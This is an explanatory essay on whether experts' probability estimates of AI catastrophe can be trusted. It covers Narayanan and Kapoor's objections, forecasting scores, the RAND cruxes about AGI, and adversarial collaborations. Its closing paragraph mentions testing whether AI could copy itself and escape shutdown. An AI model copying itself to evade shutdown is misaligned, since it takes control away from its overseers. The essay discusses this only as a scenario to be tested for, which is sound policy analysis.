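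A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that ended a civilization, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how much rarer impacts become as their energy rises. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and destroy agriculture. With AI, the unknowns are technological progress and how people govern it, and there is no comparable theory of either.

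That leaves judgment, which people might trust if the forecaster had a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no record could reveal whether someone exaggerates very small risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the events' true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, reliably telling the two apart would take around a trillion forecasts with the Brier score, or around a hundred million with the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

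These numbers are so large because the two forecasters answer different questions, and only one question in a hundred concerns a rare event. If both answered the same questions, roughly 100,000 would be enough with either score, and if all the questions concerned events with probabilities below 1%, about a thousand would be enough. A worse exaggeration would show up with even fewer questions. If someone gives 1% to each of 300 independent events and is right, about three should happen, and the chance that none do is only 5%. A habit of exaggerating small risks is therefore detectable in principle, but nobody has hundreds of resolved questions that resemble human extinction, and skill at forecasting rare floods or coups might not carry over to it.

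Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about catastrophe are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score also encourages high estimates. It gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to an event that happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose a number near the top of her range. There are also reasons to think the estimates are too low, such as the tournament's underestimates of AI progress, though these concern what AI can do rather than how dangerous it is.

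Narayanan and Kapoor's last objection is that officials don't know what to do with the numbers. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because she put the risk at only 15%. They would reserve that description for estimates about a thousand times lower. In their view, experts express vague fears as precise numbers, and policymakers then interpret those numbers as vaguely as the original fears.

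### Doubt cuts both ways

A government can't avoid the problem by ignoring the numbers. *Big bang, low bar* compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers warned of a disaster without large statistical trials to draw on. People who manage risks often have to use imprecise, contested probabilities based on experts' qualitative judgments, because doing nothing is also a choice. A minister who wants the lowest expected loss and rejects the $10 billion program in the earlier example is acting as if the probability were below 10%, whether or not she mentions a number. If she says only that the risk is "speculative," nobody can tell whether she means 5% or 0.01%.

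Vague words wouldn't have prevented Khan's misunderstanding either. Because she gave a number, others could see that she meant something very different by "optimist" than they did. Revealing such differences is the strongest practical reason to publish numbers, and the numbers don't have to be accurate to do it.

A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised another problem. The essay rejects restrictions on AI development, partly because they are "likely to increase x-risk" (existential risk). If nobody can estimate that risk reliably, it is hard to be confident that a policy would increase it. The reader agreed that governments should choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but asked whether the policies shouldn't also help if it is high.

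Narayanan and Kapoor give a partial answer in a footnote. They think the burden of proof falls on people who want to limit freedom, so high estimates need more justification than low ones. But this is a political principle, and the lack of evidence doesn't establish it. For new medicines, governments put the burden on companies, which must show that a medicine is safe before selling it. People can reasonably debate whether AI is more like a medicine or a printing press, but forecasts can't settle that question.

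Doubt doesn't favor restrictions either. Critics of precaution point out that a tiny probability of a large enough disaster could justify almost any sacrifice. *Big bang, low bar* replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. But this assumes those claims are credible, which is the point in dispute. The median skeptic in the institute's project also gave a probability of only 0.12%.

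Supporters of forecasting often add that numbers can be scored. Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasts about benchmarks, jobs and investment, where this is true. Forecasts of extinction can't be scored, and the tournament's short-run scores don't favor either camp.

The enormous spread of estimates is weaker evidence against forecasting than it looks. Suppose two people divide a catastrophe into six steps. One gives each step an 80% probability, assuming the earlier ones have happened, and the other gives each 32%. Their probabilities for the whole catastrophe are 26% and 0.11%, about as far apart as the two groups' estimates. It is not absurd for people to disagree by a factor of 2.5 about whether AI will seek power, or whether people could stop it. But given the spread, an official shouldn't treat any one estimate, or the median, as the risk.

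It also shows why publishing only the total is unhelpful. *The rationale-shaped hole at the heart of forecasting*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes forecasters with excellent records for publishing probabilities on the most important questions without the model of the world behind them. It rates the institute's adversarial collaboration as the best of the projects it discusses, because that project at least listed cruxes and measured them. But a list of cruxes is not a complete argument that someone else could check.

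So the objections about missing cases and missing theory hold against anyone who presents 10% as a finding, but they are much less damaging to a forecaster who gives a range, labels the steps and says which are guesses. Narayanan and Kapoor ask forecasters to explain clearly the process and evidence behind each forecast, rather than stop publishing, so that policymakers can judge whether it is good enough.

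### Dividing the argument about AGI

Some disagreements disappear once people define their terms. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, more than 1,300 forecasters on the website Metaculus had together given a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with this forecast, although it sounds like the opposite of their view. The question defined parity by performance on graduate examinations in mathematics, physics and computer science, which they thought was weak evidence of whether AI could replace workers.

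In their RAND report, Sarma and colleagues recommend separating what AI can do from how widely people use it and how far it transforms society. They found that shared definitions remove only some of the disagreement about AGI, and they identify three cruxes behind the rest. The observations in the table come from the indicators they suggest monitoring.

| Crux | What people disagree about | Observations that bear on it |
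|---|---|---|
| Capability | Whether larger versions of today's AI will be enough or new ideas are needed | The length of tasks AI can complete; scores on tests that developers have not seen |
| Diffusion | How quickly capable AI will change the economy | Job losses and productivity |
| Takeoff | How quickly AI will improve once it helps to build its successors | The share of AI research that AI does |

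Different answers to these questions lead to recognizable positions. "Scaling maximalists" expect more computing power and AI-assisted research to produce AGI by the late 2020s or early 2030s. Sarma and his coauthors place *AI 2027* in this group. "Paradigm shift advocates," such as the computer scientist Yann LeCun, think current methods lack something essential, like an internal model of how the world works. Their dates for AGI run from the 2030s to the 2050s or later. "Economic skeptics" may accept early dates for the technology but expect regulation, manufacturing and the slow reorganization of companies to delay its economic effects until the 2040s or later. The RAND paper cites later work by Narayanan and Kapoor for this position.

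Daniel Kokotajlo and Arvind Narayanan could therefore agree about next year's AI models and still disagree about the economy of 2035. A new record on a programming test would be evidence against LeCun's position but not against Narayanan's. The economists in Karger's survey also disagreed mostly about what a given level of AI would do to the economy, which test scores don't measure.

The capability crux is the easiest to test. If one person expects the length of tasks that AI can complete to keep doubling every few months and another expects it to level off, a year of measurements should favor one of them. Those measurements may not settle the disagreement, because developers can train models for a particular test, and the test questions sometimes end up in the training data.

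Diffusion takes longer to test, and early results can fit both views. If productivity barely rises in the first years, AI may be less useful than its supporters believed, or companies may still be reorganizing to use it. Economists call the second case a productivity J-curve. The figures can help decide between these explanations only if the two sides state beforehand how many years of weak growth would count against the J-curve.

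Takeoff has the clearest indicator, but AI companies hold most of the data. Sarma and his coauthors want the companies to adopt a standard measure of how much of their research AI does. They expect resistance, because a company that publishes the figure when others don't may invite regulation or help its competitors. Until the companies share these measurements, outsiders will have to infer them, as METR did in November, and people who distrust the inference can keep disagreeing.

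### Who benefits from a clearer disagreement

Scholars in other fields have had somewhat more success with adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked participants whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% said that beliefs had changed, 24% that they had not, and 41% that it was complicated. Scholars rarely abandoned their original theory, but some learned when their own idea held and when their opponent's did. Those collaborators could run studies together and see the results, while the participants in the institute's project could only name results that might arrive by 2030. This makes the project participants' failure to converge in eight weeks less surprising.

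The format has begun to appear in public debates. In *Anti-debate Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball on AI policy*, the science communicator Boeree presents an exchange about whether government should regulate advanced AI or leave it to the market and the heads of technology companies. After a conventional debate, Kokotajlo and the policy analyst Ball each made the best case for the other's view, criticized their own arguments and looked for a solution both could accept. Boeree calls the format experimental. Rosenberg's participants could also restate each other's arguments, so there is little reason to expect the exercise alone to change either man's estimates.

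The audience may gain more than the debaters. *Why They Disagree* (2025) tries to map the argument for outsiders without bringing the opponents together. It uses an algorithm to collect the main arguments about extinction, jobs and human relationships that leading proponents and critics of AI made on Lex Fridman's podcast, and to find the question each debate depended on. It concludes that the speakers disagreed mostly about causes and predictions, and much less about morals. Podcast guests are a narrow sample, and people may describe a moral disagreement as a factual one because facts are easier to argue about. But the conclusion fits the institute's project, where one skeptic wanted the same policy at 1% as at 25%.

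A legislator who has to act before 2030 can do so even if the two camps still disagree. She can learn from the METR question that the skeptics would take the risk more seriously if AI were found able to copy itself and escape shutdown, and that the concerned group would worry somewhat less if years of testing found no such ability. Both groups would want to know the result, so she could pay for the tests now and ask each side to write down beforehand what it would count as a pass.
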